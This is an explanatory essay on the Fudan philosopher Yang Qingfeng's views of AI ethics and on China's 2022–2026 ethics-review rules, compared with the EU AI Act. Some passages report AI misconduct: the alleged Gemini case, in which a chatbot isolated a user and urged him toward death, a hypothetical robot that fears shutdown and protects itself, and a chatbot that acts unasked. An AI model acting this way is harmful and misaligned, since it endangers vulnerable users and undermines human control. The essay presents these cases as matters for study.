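# Yang Qingfeng on AI ethics and the ethical governance of AI in China

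## Who is Yang Qingfeng, and which Chinese rules is he responding to?

Yang Qingfeng (born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai. He writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence and the role ethics should play in how China governs it. In 2022 the Chinese leadership set out a national policy on "science and technology ethics" (*keji lunli*), the official term for the values and rules that research and technology development should follow. Since December 2023 universities, hospitals and companies have had to submit certain kinds of projects to an ethics review committee, and in March 2026 AI got its own review rules.

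Yang came to AI through two earlier interests, memory and the phenomenology of technology. The phenomenology of technology is the study of how tools change the way people perceive the world and act in it. A phenomenologist might ask how the telephone has changed the feeling that another person is near. Yang published an introduction to the field in 2005 and, in 2015, *Flying Albatross*, a book on the American philosopher Don Ihde, one of its founders. From about 2017, most of the titles on his publication list, in Fudan University's *Qingfeng Yang* (2026), concern memory, data or intelligent machines. They include his 2020 book, *Memory Studies and Artificial Intelligence*.

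He explained the connection in an interview with Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Minds and Machines*. People used to picture memory as words carved in stone that slowly wear away. Yang prefers the newer view that the mind keeps rebuilding its past and selects what bears on the present, and he thinks AI research could use this idea of relevance. He also uses psychologists' categories of memory to look for gaps in AI. He said the language models of mid-2025 were good at semantic memory (facts) but had difficulty with procedural memory (skills) and episodic memory (events one has lived through). He also said he moved into the philosophy of AI in 2017, about when AI became a national strategy in China, and called the ethics of technology his "true passion".

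Yang once chaired the philosophy department at Shanghai University. He now supervises doctoral students in Fudan University's School of Philosophy and is a research fellow at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. Fudan set up the institute with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, and it opened on 13 November 2022. It has eight full-time researchers, led by the philosopher Wang Guoyu. According to Fudan's *CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future*, the science ministry has formally accepted the institute's guidelines on AI in medicine. The institute's staff and a partner institute have built "Mirror", an AI agent that helps with ethics reviews, which Fudan and one of its hospitals have tried out.

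### The three national documents

Before 2022, China had many AI principles but lacked procedures for applying them. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a study from a German research institute on China, found a large gap between the broad principles and the standards, laws or company rules that would put them into practice. Few firms had gone further than publishing a code. The facial recognition company Megvii had an ethics committee on paper, but one of its listed international members said he had never joined.

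The first of the three documents came in March 2022, from the top of both the Party and the state: the General Office of the CCP Central Committee and General Office of the State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). "Opinions" in this sense are a policy directive, and part of the directive was that lawmakers should turn important ethical norms into law. Its first requirement is "ethics first", which means dealing with ethical problems at the source, with the stress on prevention, and keeping ethics in view through the whole course of a project. Five principles follow:

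- advance human wellbeing
- respect the right to life
- uphold fairness and justice
- control risks
- stay open and transparent

The two offices put the main responsibility on the organisations that do the research, and required those working in life sciences, medicine and AI to set up ethics committees. The offices also wanted a national learned society for the subject, but it has been slow to form. In November 2025, when Yang's institute organised a third national forum for the society, the host was still "preparatory", according to Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025).

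China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out how ethics review works in its trial Measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), in force since 1 December 2023. The Measures apply to every science. A project needs review if it involves human participants (including their samples or personal data), uses laboratory animals, or involves neither directly but may still create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The organisation's own committee reviews the project, applying the five principles of 2022. The committee must have at least seven members, including scientists, ethicists, lawyers and some outsiders. An organisation in AI, medicine or a similar field must have such a committee if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the ministry left undefined.

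The covering notice, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), lists CAST among the ten bodies that issued these Measures. CAST also signed the 2025 draft of the AI rules. One of the two founders of Yang's institute was therefore involved in the rules he comments on. This is relevant when weighing his judgement of them, though it doesn't make him CAST's spokesman.

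The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued the third document, the trial Measures for AI ethics review and services. The Measures took effect on 20 March 2026, the date on the official text reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), the integrity bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences. The public announcement followed on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). In its official explainer, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry presents the new rules as adapting the 2023 procedure to AI. The 2023 Measures still apply to anything the new rules don't cover.

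Article 9 of the final rules makes every university, institute and company developing AI responsible for reviewing its own AI work, but it ties the duty to form an ethics committee to the 2023 Measures, which require one only for sensitive research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial English translation, incorrectly states that all these organisations must form one. The draft of August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), required committees of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". The duty now depends on the subject of the research instead of the organisation's means, so lack of money no longer exempts a laboratory doing sensitive work. An organisation without a committee, or with one that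 can't handle the review, can send its project to an outside "service centre" under government supervision.

Article 15 gives reviewers six things to look at:

- Human wellbeing: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: how developers choose training data, and what they do against bias and "algorithmic exploitation".
- Control and trustworthiness: whether the system holds up in unusual conditions, whether users can steer it and step in, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
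- Transparency: whether developers disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks, and try to make it explainable.
- Accountability: whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether personal data are safe from collection through to use.

The draft had five headings. The final text moves wellbeing from last to first and adds a heading for privacy. Other changes loosen the rules. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", whereas the final text covers only the expected application. The final text also drops a clause calling for logs good enough to identify the responsible party when something goes wrong. The ministry tightened the penalty provisions, however, by adding the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws to the one statute named in the draft.

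It is still unclear how this works in practice. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reported a six-month trial of the system, starting on 1 June 2026, in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI.

### A companion chatbot under review

Suppose a university laboratory wants to build a chatbot that talks with lonely students every evening, remembers what they said and responds to their mood.

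The project almost certainly needs review, since the 2026 Measures cover AI research that may endanger human dignity or health. Officials are concerned about this kind of harm, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as reasons for the pilot program. If the laboratory tests the chatbot on students, the 2023 rules also require it to get their informed consent, because the tests are research on human participants.

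The head of the project applies to the university's committee. The application has to explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the product and who is meant to use it. It also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, a plan for handling them and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee can have two members review a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. Lonely people may come to depend on this machine, which is a greater risk, so the project goes to a full meeting. At least five members must attend, and together they must have expertise in AI, its applications, ethics and law.

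The members will probably ask what the chatbot does when a student writes about suicide at three in the morning. They will probably also ask whether a student can make it forget something, or switch it off without being coaxed to stay. Two of the six points conflict in this case. Accountability requires full logs, but the logs record intimate conversations, so privacy requires the laboratory to keep them short and secure. The Measures don't rank the two, so the members have to resolve the conflict themselves.

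They have 30 days to decide, and a decision requires the agreement of two thirds of those present. They can approve the project, reject it, or send it back for revision and a second review. (The Geopolitechs translation calls this last outcome "approval after modification", which sounds milder than the Chinese.) A laboratory that disagrees has three working days to appeal.

A second stage may follow. For three kinds of AI project the committee's approval is only preliminary, and a panel of outside experts organised by the provincial authorities or a ministry must re-examine it:

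- "human–machine fusion" systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health
- systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The middle category shows that "ethics" in these documents includes the state's concern with political stability. The chatbot may belong in the first category. It plainly influences emotions, but it is unclear whether a chat program counts as "fusion", because the Measures don't define the term. The university's own committee decides. If it decides that the chatbot qualifies, the panel must have at least five members, none of them from that committee, and report within 30 days. Projects that already face registration or licensing under other AI rules can skip this stage if those rules make ethical compliance a condition.

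After approval, the laboratory must report any change in the risks. The committee reviews the project again, normally at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the expert list, and can suspend or stop the work. A public launch would make further laws apply, including the 2026 rules on human-like interactive services. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) count these rules among China's main AI regulations in their law-firm guide, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

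The weak point is the committee's independence. The university must let the committee work freely, but it also houses and funds it, and presumably wants the project to succeed. Only the listed projects are guaranteed an outside review. Timing is also a problem, because the main review takes place at the planning stage, before any student has used the product. Dependence on a companion builds up over months, so it could easily be discovered late if checks are yearly.

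### Yang's interventions

Yang's main public statements on AI ethics began before these rules and have continued alongside them:

- 2020: "An Analysis of Ethical Principle of AI", an article in the journal *Philosophical Analysis*, two years before the Opinions.
- April 2025: *Superintelligence: A Minority Report*, also known as "ASI: Minority Report", which came out at the Shanghai Forum. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in the main kinds of thinking and acting. Yang hosted a session at the forum on "ultraintelligent" machines.
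- 17 July 2026: "Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI", by 杨, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in Chinese *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*. Yang led the twelve writers, who propose ethical contracts between people and intelligent machines. His institute and Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) released it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, four months after the AI Measures took effect. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) describes it as a follow-up to the Minority Report.

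## What does Yang think ethics can do in governance, and what is the philosopher's part?

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe ethics as seeking the "laws of freedom" and setting norms for conduct. The phrase echoes Kant, who contrasted the laws of nature, by which everything happens, with the laws by which free beings ought to act. A philosopher can only try to persuade a company that ignores a principle, and cannot fine it as a court can when a company breaks a statute. The authors call this weakness the "fragility" of ethics. They think it was hardly noticeable while AI ethics was mainly theory, and became a real problem once people expected principles to guide products.

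Lawmakers, organisations and engineers have each tried to strengthen AI ethics, in ways the authors call legalization, institutionalization and engineering. In the earlier example of the chatbot for lonely students, the principle is that a user must be free to leave. Legislators can ban designs that coax people to stay and fine the companies that use them. A university can write the principle into its review procedure and staff rules. Engineers can build an off switch that works at the first request and record every failure for an auditor to check.

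Each of these gives the principle some force, but Yang and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, heavy regulation can stifle innovation, which is why some lawyers prefer framework laws, or provisions that declare an aim without attaching a penalty. These options give up some of the force that ethics sought from law. Second, relying on law can weaken ethics itself. Yang and colleagues hold that ethical principles have a "reflective and critical function" that goes beyond any legal code, so ethics can't simply become a branch of law.

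They give no example, but one is the duty to assess misuse, which the ministry dropped from the draft of China's AI Measures. A lawyer can tell a laboratory that it may now leave misuse out, but the claim that it shouldn't, or that the ministry was wrong to drop the duty, requires an ethical argument.

This makes fragility look less like a defect. Anyone who wants to judge the law needs a standard from outside it, and no court will enforce such a standard. The authors come close to this conclusion. They observe that the search for laws of freedom is "gradually weakening" as the three trends advance, but they still look for ways to make ethics enforceable.

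### Sorting ethical issues by their effect on innovation

Only some ethical issues are suitable for engineers to handle, so the authors propose a way to sort them. They ask how an issue affects innovation and use three criteria: whether it disturbs the "foundational order", whether engineers can solve it, and whether dealing with it brings "governance gains". They don't define either quoted term.

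| | Constrains innovation | Absorbed into innovation | Promotes innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational order | Undermines or restructures it | Leaves it alone | Consolidates it |
| Technical solution | No | Yes | Feasible, but engineering alone isn't enough |
| Governance gains | None | Not stated | Yes |
| Examples | Justice, the digital divide | Privacy, value alignment (making AI act on human values) | "Technology for the good" |
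| Response | Prudence | Engineering | "Technology for the good", with legal or institutional safeguards |

The idea makes practical sense because a review committee shouldn't spend its time on faults that programmers can fix, or leave programmers to settle conflicts of values.

Privacy, however, only partly fits the middle column. Suppose the chatbot's developers strip the students' names from the stored conversations. Ma (2026), in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, explains why that may not be enough. Some rules release a company from its duties once it has anonymized a dataset, so nobody has to monitor what happens next. A buyer can then combine the data with another set and identify the students. Ma wants checks throughout the life of the data, which is a job for an institution. Someone also has to decide whether a university should keep a record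 of its students' loneliness at all.

Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues describe a conflict over privacy that they say a machine must not settle. A system must enter a home to save someone, but a privacy rule forbids it. In their scheme, the system stops and refers the case to a human committee. If they are right, privacy can't be only an engineering problem.

Justice has the opposite difficulty. The authors put it among the issues that engineers can't solve, yet their discussion of bias lists technical remedies, such as rebalancing the data and measuring how fairly a system treats different groups. If a hospital takes bookings only through an AI assistant, engineers can teach the assistant to understand dialect and to speak slowly to older patients. But the hospital must also decide whether to pay for a staffed counter for people without a smartphone, and that depends on whose needs it puts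 first. It is also hard to see why a fair decision would bring no governance gains, since patients who can get an appointment will probably trust the hospital more.

The scheme would work better if it sorted the parts of an issue instead of whole issues, so that privacy and justice could each appear in more than one column. Two other problems would also need fixing. The first column is described as "alignment-oriented", but value alignment is in the second, and the only example in the third column is the same phrase as the response recommended for it.

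### Does innovation come first?

The authors write that the "ultimate purpose" of their approach is to build a country strong in science and technology. Taken literally, that makes ethics a means. Their table supports this reading, because in it they grade ethical issues by their effect on innovation and reserve legal and institutional safeguards for the ones that help. For justice they prescribe "prudence", which could mean caution about releasing an unjust system or caution about pressing claims of justice when they hinder innovation. The authors don't say which they mean, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone the system treats badly.

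Some of this language also appears in Chinese policy. In the 2022 Opinions, the Party and state offices name self-reliance in science and technology as a goal of ethics governance, and call ethics an important guarantee for the healthy development of science. But they also name controlling risks and benefiting humanity, and they want innovation and risk prevention to go together. Yang and his co-authors go further than the policy in that one sentence, because the Opinions don't single out national strength as the ultimate purpose of ethics.

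Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yang and colleagues give ethics more independence. They take up questions from the critical philosophy of technology about who controls data and computing power, who benefits from automation, and who loses from it. They would have little reason to ask these questions if they thought ethics existed only to speed up innovation.

A companion booklet, *放心与放大* (roughly "Reassurance and Empowerment", 2026), offers better evidence. Yang wrote it with Li Kaiyang, a doctoral student in philosophy at Fudan. They treat reassurance as the basic requirement, meaning that people must be able to understand the grounds for a system's decisions, to object or stop the process, and to find out who is responsible for any harm. Where a system helps with medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing, they hold that the right to object is a minimum condition that efficiency may not override.

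Yang and Li treat empowerment as the direction for governance, and they test for it by asking whether a person can still deal with a similar problem alone when the machine is gone. A student who lets a chatbot write every difficult message to a friend may send better messages and still fail this test. Yang and Li think governance needs both reassurance and empowerment. Reassurance alone may keep people safe without extending what they can do, while a system that only empowers people may be efficient but leave them with no good way to appeal.

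Yang and Li credit the slogan behind the booklet to the Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to the Chinese internet company Tencent and which they describe as an invited partner. They say the views are their own and don't represent the institute's position. The table's "technology for the good" is an older Tencent motto and also appears in the Opinions. Tencent's role calls for some caution, because the company sells products to which these standards would apply, and Yang and Li don't test any of them. They do warn that companies could use computing power and user data to build monopolies, and that ethical appeals alone won't produce a fair distribution in that case, which is another instance of the fragility problem. They therefore ask institutions to guarantee the right to object and to settle in advance who is responsible.

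### Three stages of ethical governance

In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues describe ethical governance as a system that deepens in three stages. At first, governance addresses particular ethical problems, as when the authorities stepped in after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Later, governments use ethics as an instrument, for example when a committee has a chatbot redesigned before any student talks to it. Finally, ethical governance becomes the goal people pursue.

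The paper covers all this in one sentence, without examples, and the last stage is the least clear. It may mean that those who govern must also act ethically, so the committee would have to give the students reasons and perhaps a say in the rules. Whatever it means, it is hard to reconcile with the "ultimate purpose" of national strength in science, because if ethical governance is an end in itself, it can't also be just a means to another end.

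China's 2026 AI Measures fit the second stage. The authors write that, with the Measures in place, it has become more urgent to put the ethical response to superintelligence into practice. This is a big leap, because the Measures create an immediate need for people who can review ordinary projects, such as chatbots and driving systems, while the authors respond mainly with a plan for machines that surpass human beings.

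Their warning about paperwork is more immediately useful to a reviewer. "Full life-cycle" governance, which they illustrate with the EU's AI Act, attaches ethical requirements to every stage of a system from design to monitoring. They fear that it can become "superficial paper compliance", where developers file assessment reports and audit records but leave the design unchanged. A fixed sequence of stages also suits AI badly, because developers keep updating a system and users take it into new settings. Slower harms, such as people's growing dependence on machines, may never be recorded in the paperwork.

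The authors don't direct this at China's Measures, but the same thing could happen there, especially where a committee checks only once a year. They want to replace a "product" mindset with a "practice" mindset, which means studying how people live with a system as well as whether it complies.

Ma, who teaches at Suzhou University of Science and Technology, criticises ethics review itself on similar grounds. She thinks reviewers tend to turn principles into a checklist and to balance them mechanically when they conflict. Her remedy is more definite. She recommends "reflective equilibrium", a method described by the American philosopher John Rawls, in which a person compares a considered judgement about a case with a general principle and, if they clash, revises one or the other until they fit. Ma uses a later version, by Norman Daniels, that also brings in background theories from science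 and philosophy. Suppose a committee approves the chatbot and then learns that students are dropping their friends. It would reconsider the approval, and perhaps also its idea of what counts as harm. Ma wants set thresholds that trigger such a new round, a rule that a committee could adopt more readily than a change of mindset.

Yang has said little in public about the national rules. In *On Popularization of Artificial Intelligence*, Yang (2024) writes briefly and approvingly about the Opinions, which he dates to 2021 instead of 2022. He writes that, together with other policies, they provide a basis for governing AI ethics in China and place limits on companies. He seems to have published no comment on the 2023 Measures, which had been in force for nearly four months when he submitted the article.

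In *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology* (2022), Ji Haiqing, a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, reads the Opinions as a move from passive governance, which deals with bad consequences, to active governance, which starts at the source and continues through to use. This shift resembles the step from the first to the second stage in the 2026 report. Ji also sees the scope of ethics widening from the professional ethics of researchers and engineers to the ethics of the technologies they produce.

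Ji then picks out two priorities: "ethics dumping" (taking research that would be unacceptable at home to a place with weaker rules) and technology that enhances human abilities. Yang's brief remarks are not as specific. He values the Opinions because they give governance a basis and bind companies, whereas Ji is interested in how early they apply and how much they cover.

### The philosopher's part

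Zhou, who interviewed Yang for the 2025 Shanghai Forum, summarizes him as stressing the value of "critical voices" in AI governance. In the answers that follow, Yang sounds more like a partner of the scientists than a critic. He says China needs "scientists equipped with a philosophical mind", who can make better use of technology and cope with the challenges it brings. He wants an approach that is "human-oriented, rather than human-centered", but doesn't explain the difference. He also thinks philosophers can gain from AI because it gives them new questions. For instance, some AI agents now learn from their own experience instead of from human data, which raises the question of what knowledge is.

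His 2024 article has more to say about the philosopher's work. Yang distinguishes three ways of telling the public about AI:

- The scientific account rests on neuroscience and computer science, and joins researchers and industry in the pursuit of more powerful systems. Yang thinks it gives people a rational basis for the future but doesn't help them to understand themselves.
- The science-fiction account asks what will become of humanity. Its films about murderous machines, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* series, feed fear and make the public less willing to accept AI.
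- The poetic account comes from literature, and imagines a changed, "posthuman" humanity in hopeful colours.

Yang thinks scientists should provide a road map to superintelligence and writers should imagine the possible futures. Philosophers should explain what superintelligence is and help people see, by reason and without panic, that it has moved from fiction into science.

Yang gives a good example of such work himself. He thinks the greater danger of AI is an intelligent environment that closes around people, rather than the attacking monster most people imagine. Homes and hospitals fill with sensors that continuously track people's condition, and people gradually lose their role as decision-makers. He calls this a "digital cage", after the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of industrial society. He also reports scientists' view that such sensors can reveal health problems nobody would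 otherwise notice. His condition is that people must remain able to adjust the environment. A reviewer who has read this might ask whether an old woman can switch off the sensors in her own bedroom, which an accuracy test would not check.

Yang's division of labour has a weak point. He tells scientists to produce the road map "instead of quarrelling", because their disputes leave the public confused. But if experts disagree about whether superintelligence is near, or even possible, the public needs to know that. A philosopher who explains the nature of superintelligence before experts agree may make the question look more settled than it is. Yang is more open about disputes inside companies. He calls it painful that Ilya Sutskever, who feared the ultimate dangers of AI, lost the power struggle at OpenAI, and he blames an attitude that puts capital above everything.

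Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, doubts that philosophical work of this kind helps those who govern very much. In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, Wang (2026) counts 7,103 articles on science and technology ethics in leading Chinese journals up to 2024, most of them from 2019 or later. He mentions Yang's institute as one sign of this growth. Most of this research is normative, meaning that it asks what people ought to do, and he thinks it seldom helps with actual decisions. Organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, but these produced few concrete measures.

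Wang wants researchers to use surveys, case studies, social media analysis and simulations. One of his examples is a finding that Chinese people often cite American blockbusters when they argue about the ethics of technology. This supports Yang's suspicion that films shape the debate, for which Yang offered no data. Showing that the films make people reject AI would take a further study.

Facts of this sort also have limits. Wang reports that an analysis of online comments after the gene-editing scandal found some people cared more about China getting ahead than about international ethical standards. A regulator should know that, but it doesn't show that those people were right. Wang concedes that normative research offers insight into basic questions, and a committee still needs someone who can explain why a popular view is mistaken.

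His criticism applies most strongly to the innovation table. Whether privacy rules slow laboratories down and whether demands for justice hold innovation back are questions of fact, but Yang and his co-authors answer both without offering any figures. They could collect some, since one of the twelve, Zhu Linfan, does experimental research on ethics.

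## How does Yang differ from Western AI ethics and risk frameworks?

One of Yang's first criticisms in AI ethics was of a Chinese document, the Shanghai Declaration, which a committee of young computer scientists issued in August 2019. Its eight commitments include privacy, fairness, transparent algorithms and accountability. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, cites Yang's 2020 article in *Philosophical Analysis* for the criticism that the declaration puts technology first and reduces ethical problems to technical ones.

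Fudan University's *Yang, Qingfeng* gives the article's subtitle in English as "Based on the Difficult Problem of AI", which suggests that Yang started from the hard problems of AI and used them to examine the principles. His criticism of the declaration is hard to reconcile with the 2026 innovation table, in which he and his co-authors leave privacy and value alignment to engineers.

### Three assumptions about AI

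In the 2026 report, Yang and colleagues turn from principles to risk. They take two reports as typical of current thinking: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. In their account, analysts who think this way identify a risk, estimate how likely and severe it is, and then choose technical or institutional controls. They find the same method in a Chinese framework by the organisation Concordia AI, which sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for misuse, loss of control, unintended harm and systemic risk.

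The authors accept that the method works for ordinary AI. They think it will fail for general AI and superintelligence, because it rests on three assumptions:

- **Continuity:** narrow AI (good at one kind of task), general AI (about as capable as a person across many fields) and superintelligence are stages of one smooth development.
- **Levels:** AI systems can be ranked. Google DeepMind, for example, ranks their ability from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 ("superhuman"), and ranks their autonomy separately, from tool to agent.
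- **Instrument:** AI is a tool, so its dangers come from misuse, malfunction or loss of control.

The criticism of levels is the least convincing. In the Chinese original, the authors treat tiers of risk as the counterpart of levels of ability, but a system's risk doesn't depend only on its ability. A crude program that ranks job applicants can do more harm than a brilliant one that plays chess. The EU's AI Act sorts systems largely by use, as the authors recognise elsewhere when they discuss it under "scenario-based" ethics. An argument against ranking machines by ability therefore does not count against the Act's tiers.

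### The case against continuity

The fullest criticism of continuity theory is Yang's (2025) *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, published in *Social Sciences in China*. According to Yang, the theory makes four claims. First, the types of AI develop from one another and all remain tools. Second, machines imitate people, then match them, then surpass them. Third, engineers approach general intelligence step by step, from the programmable computer through machine learning to models trained to follow instructions. Fourth, superintelligence is the last stage. Yang admits that the theory is very attractive.

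He compares the actual development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and describes three ruptures. The technological rupture is AI's change from tool to agent. In the philosophical rupture, AI goes from only helping people know things to being a knower in its own right. The ontological rupture concerns existence itself and affects how people live and understand themselves.

The chatbot for lonely students can illustrate all three. At first it drafts a message to a friend when a student asks. Later it decides that the friendship needs repair and writes to the friend unasked, which makes it an agent. The student comes to trust its account of the friendship over her own, so it counts as the one who knows. In the end she can't work out what she feels about anyone without consulting it.

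Yang and Li write in their booklet that a tool responds to an input, while an agent may change its route and set itself new sub-goals along the way. They warn that people who keep treating an agent as a tool will give it the wrong permissions and misjudge who is responsible when something goes wrong. They also think continuity theory explains why AI performs better each year, but not why the ethical tensions have grown so much sharper.

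This is a good argument against complacency, but a weaker one against the view that AI improves smoothly. Yang and Li define a rupture as the crossing of a threshold, after which "more of the same" no longer describes the difference. Gradual improvement can cross such a threshold, just as water that heats gradually still boils. Someone who holds that view can therefore accept all three ruptures. They only have to give up the idea that slightly stricter versions of current rules will suit future AI systems.

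The first rupture also doesn't depend on superintelligence, because companies already sell agents that plan and act. Yang doesn't assume that a rupture must be a disaster. In a 2026 article on superintelligence, Yang allows that it may be able to solve ontological problems.

### Robots as potential "others"

Yang attacked the tool view most directly in remarks to the magazine Xinmin Weekly in March 2025. He said people should avoid a "complete tool theory" of humanoid robots and regard them as "potential others". In philosophy, an "other" is someone who has their own standpoint, as opposed to a thing to be used. Yang called robots only "potential" others, so he wasn't saying that today's robots already have such a standpoint.

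Yang wanted basic principles on how far these robots may interact with people and how extensive their rights should be. He would fix their basic ethical settings firmly, but allow them some unsupervised learning and not restrict their ability to evolve. In the same interview, he warned that a robot might come to fear being switched off, protect itself, and then hurt someone out of resentment. He didn't say how the fixed settings would survive in a robot that is free to evolve, an urgent question given the danger he described.

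Chinese philosophers disagree about this. Hou reports that Duan Weiwen called AI only a "quasi-subject" in 2017, because it imitates what a subject does without having will or self-awareness. (Duan was later an expert adviser on the 2026 report.) Peng Guoxiang, who draws on the old Chinese idea that all things form one body, rejects the view that AI is merely a tool under human control and thinks a conscious AI could become a friend.

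### Spherical risk

Yang also worried in that interview that people might become emotionally dependent on a machine that seems to understand them. In 2026 he and his co-authors used ideas from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk to build a theory of risk around this kind of harm.

Sloterdijk holds that people always live inside shared spaces, or "spheres", and become who they are there. He distinguishes three forms. A bubble is an intimate space for two, such as a mother and child or a pair of lovers. A globe is a large collective, such as a nation or a religious community. Foam is the condition of modern society, in which many small bubbles press against one another, connected and isolated at once.

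Yang and colleagues think people and AI now form spheres together. A spherical risk grows inside that relationship, through many small exchanges, and changes what the person wants, feels and believes. Asking the person whether the relationship is good for them is therefore not enough, because it has helped shape their answer. In the usual picture, by contrast, a risk comes from outside and strikes a person who otherwise stays the same, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.

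Their example is the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American. By their account, he formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later, and his father then took legal action against Google. They write that Gemini cut Gavalas off from the real world and urged him to take five steps to obtain a body for his "digital wife". When these failed, they write, it persuaded him to leave his own body so that the two could meet in a digital world. They present all this as fact and leave out Google's side, but these are grave allegations about a matter in dispute.

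Yang and his co-authors attribute the case to a distorted bubble, and reject the explanations that it was a technical fault or a psychological problem in the user. They argue that Gemini took the place of a lover or relative but couldn't fulfil the duties of one, and that Gavalas had nothing to cushion him when the relationship came under strain. The relationship was unequal from the start, in their view, because Gavalas had emotional needs and Gemini had no consciousness or moral agency.

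Following this idea, a committee reviewing the student chatbot could ask whether its users still confide in friends and whether they can stop using it without distress, neither of which an accuracy test would measure. In Sloterdijk's terms, the committee would be checking that the students still live in foam, with many relationships that can break and form again, and haven't shut themselves in a bubble with one machine.

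The authors go too far when they claim that such risks can't be measured as probabilities or reduced by technical adjustments. Researchers can compare groups of users, even though nobody can predict what one conversation will do to one person. The report's own bibliography includes a 2026 paper in *Science* titled *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. If the allegations about Gemini are true, engineers might have made a difference by designing the system to drop the romantic story at the first sign of danger and direct the man to human help.

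The Gemini example also raises a problem for how the Chinese text classifies risks. The text assigns "empirical" risks, such as misinformation and misuse, to narrow and general AI, and "ontological" risks, which change how people exist, to superintelligence. But Gemini in 2025 was an ordinary commercial chatbot. If it could produce a spherical risk, then this kind of risk doesn't require superintelligence, and the classification fails. That makes the concept more useful to regulators, who can apply it to products already on sale, but it weakens the claim that superintelligence brings a wholly new kind of danger.

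### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems into four risk tiers: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Yang and his co-authors grant that this approach is practical for policymakers. Their main objection is that regulators must identify and classify risks in advance, although many appear only as people use a system. They add that a tier is a fixed label that doesn't describe how a small risk grows into a large one.

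They also point to the Act's delays. Technical standards were supposed to help companies meet the duties for high-risk AI systems by turning principles such as fairness into requirements an auditor can check, but the standards weren't ready in time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would tie the start of these duties to the availability of the standards. The authors see the problems with the standards as a sign that the world needs a new model of governance.

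The delay is weak evidence for that. Experts can be slow to agree on a standard even when the category it serves makes sense, and the EU has kept the duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The authors also count missing standards for "unacceptable" systems as part of the failure, but the Act bans those practices, so companies need no standard for building such systems. The first bans took effect in February 2025. Another, on apps that make fake nude pictures of people, began to apply this month, according to the European Commission (December 2026), in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying".

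Besides classification, the Act also requires monitoring after release, as the authors acknowledge. Its ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm is also relevant to spherical risk. It is legally debatable whether a chatbot's conversation with a vulnerable user counts as such a technique.

The objection is still partly right. The monitoring duty applies to high-risk systems, which usually don't include general companion chatbots. The maker of such a chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but this would do little to help someone who already knows that and has fallen in love with it. The Act could therefore miss harm that develops slowly from a product that looked harmless at launch. China's 2026 Measures have a similar weakness, because officials also decide in advance which kinds of project need a second review by outside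 experts.

### The physician Bian Que

Yang and his co-authors turn to the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese political classic from the third century BC, to bring time into governance. In it, the physician Bian Que warns Duke Huan of Cai of an illness in his skin that will get worse without treatment. The duke feels well and remarks that doctors like to treat healthy people and take the credit. Bian Que warns him again ten days later, when the illness is in his muscles, and ten days after that, when it is in his intestines and stomach. The duke ignores him both times. At the fourth visit Bian Que sees him and runs away, because the illness has reached the marrow and nothing can be done.

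The authors match each stage of the illness to a stage of AI risk:

| Place of the illness | Remedy in the tale | AI risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Hot compresses | Minor hazard | Ethical guidelines |
| Muscles | Acupuncture | More severe | Mandatory regulation |
| Intestines and stomach | Medicinal brews | Substantial | Stricter institutional limits |
| Marrow | None | Conduct that breaks the law | Legal measures |

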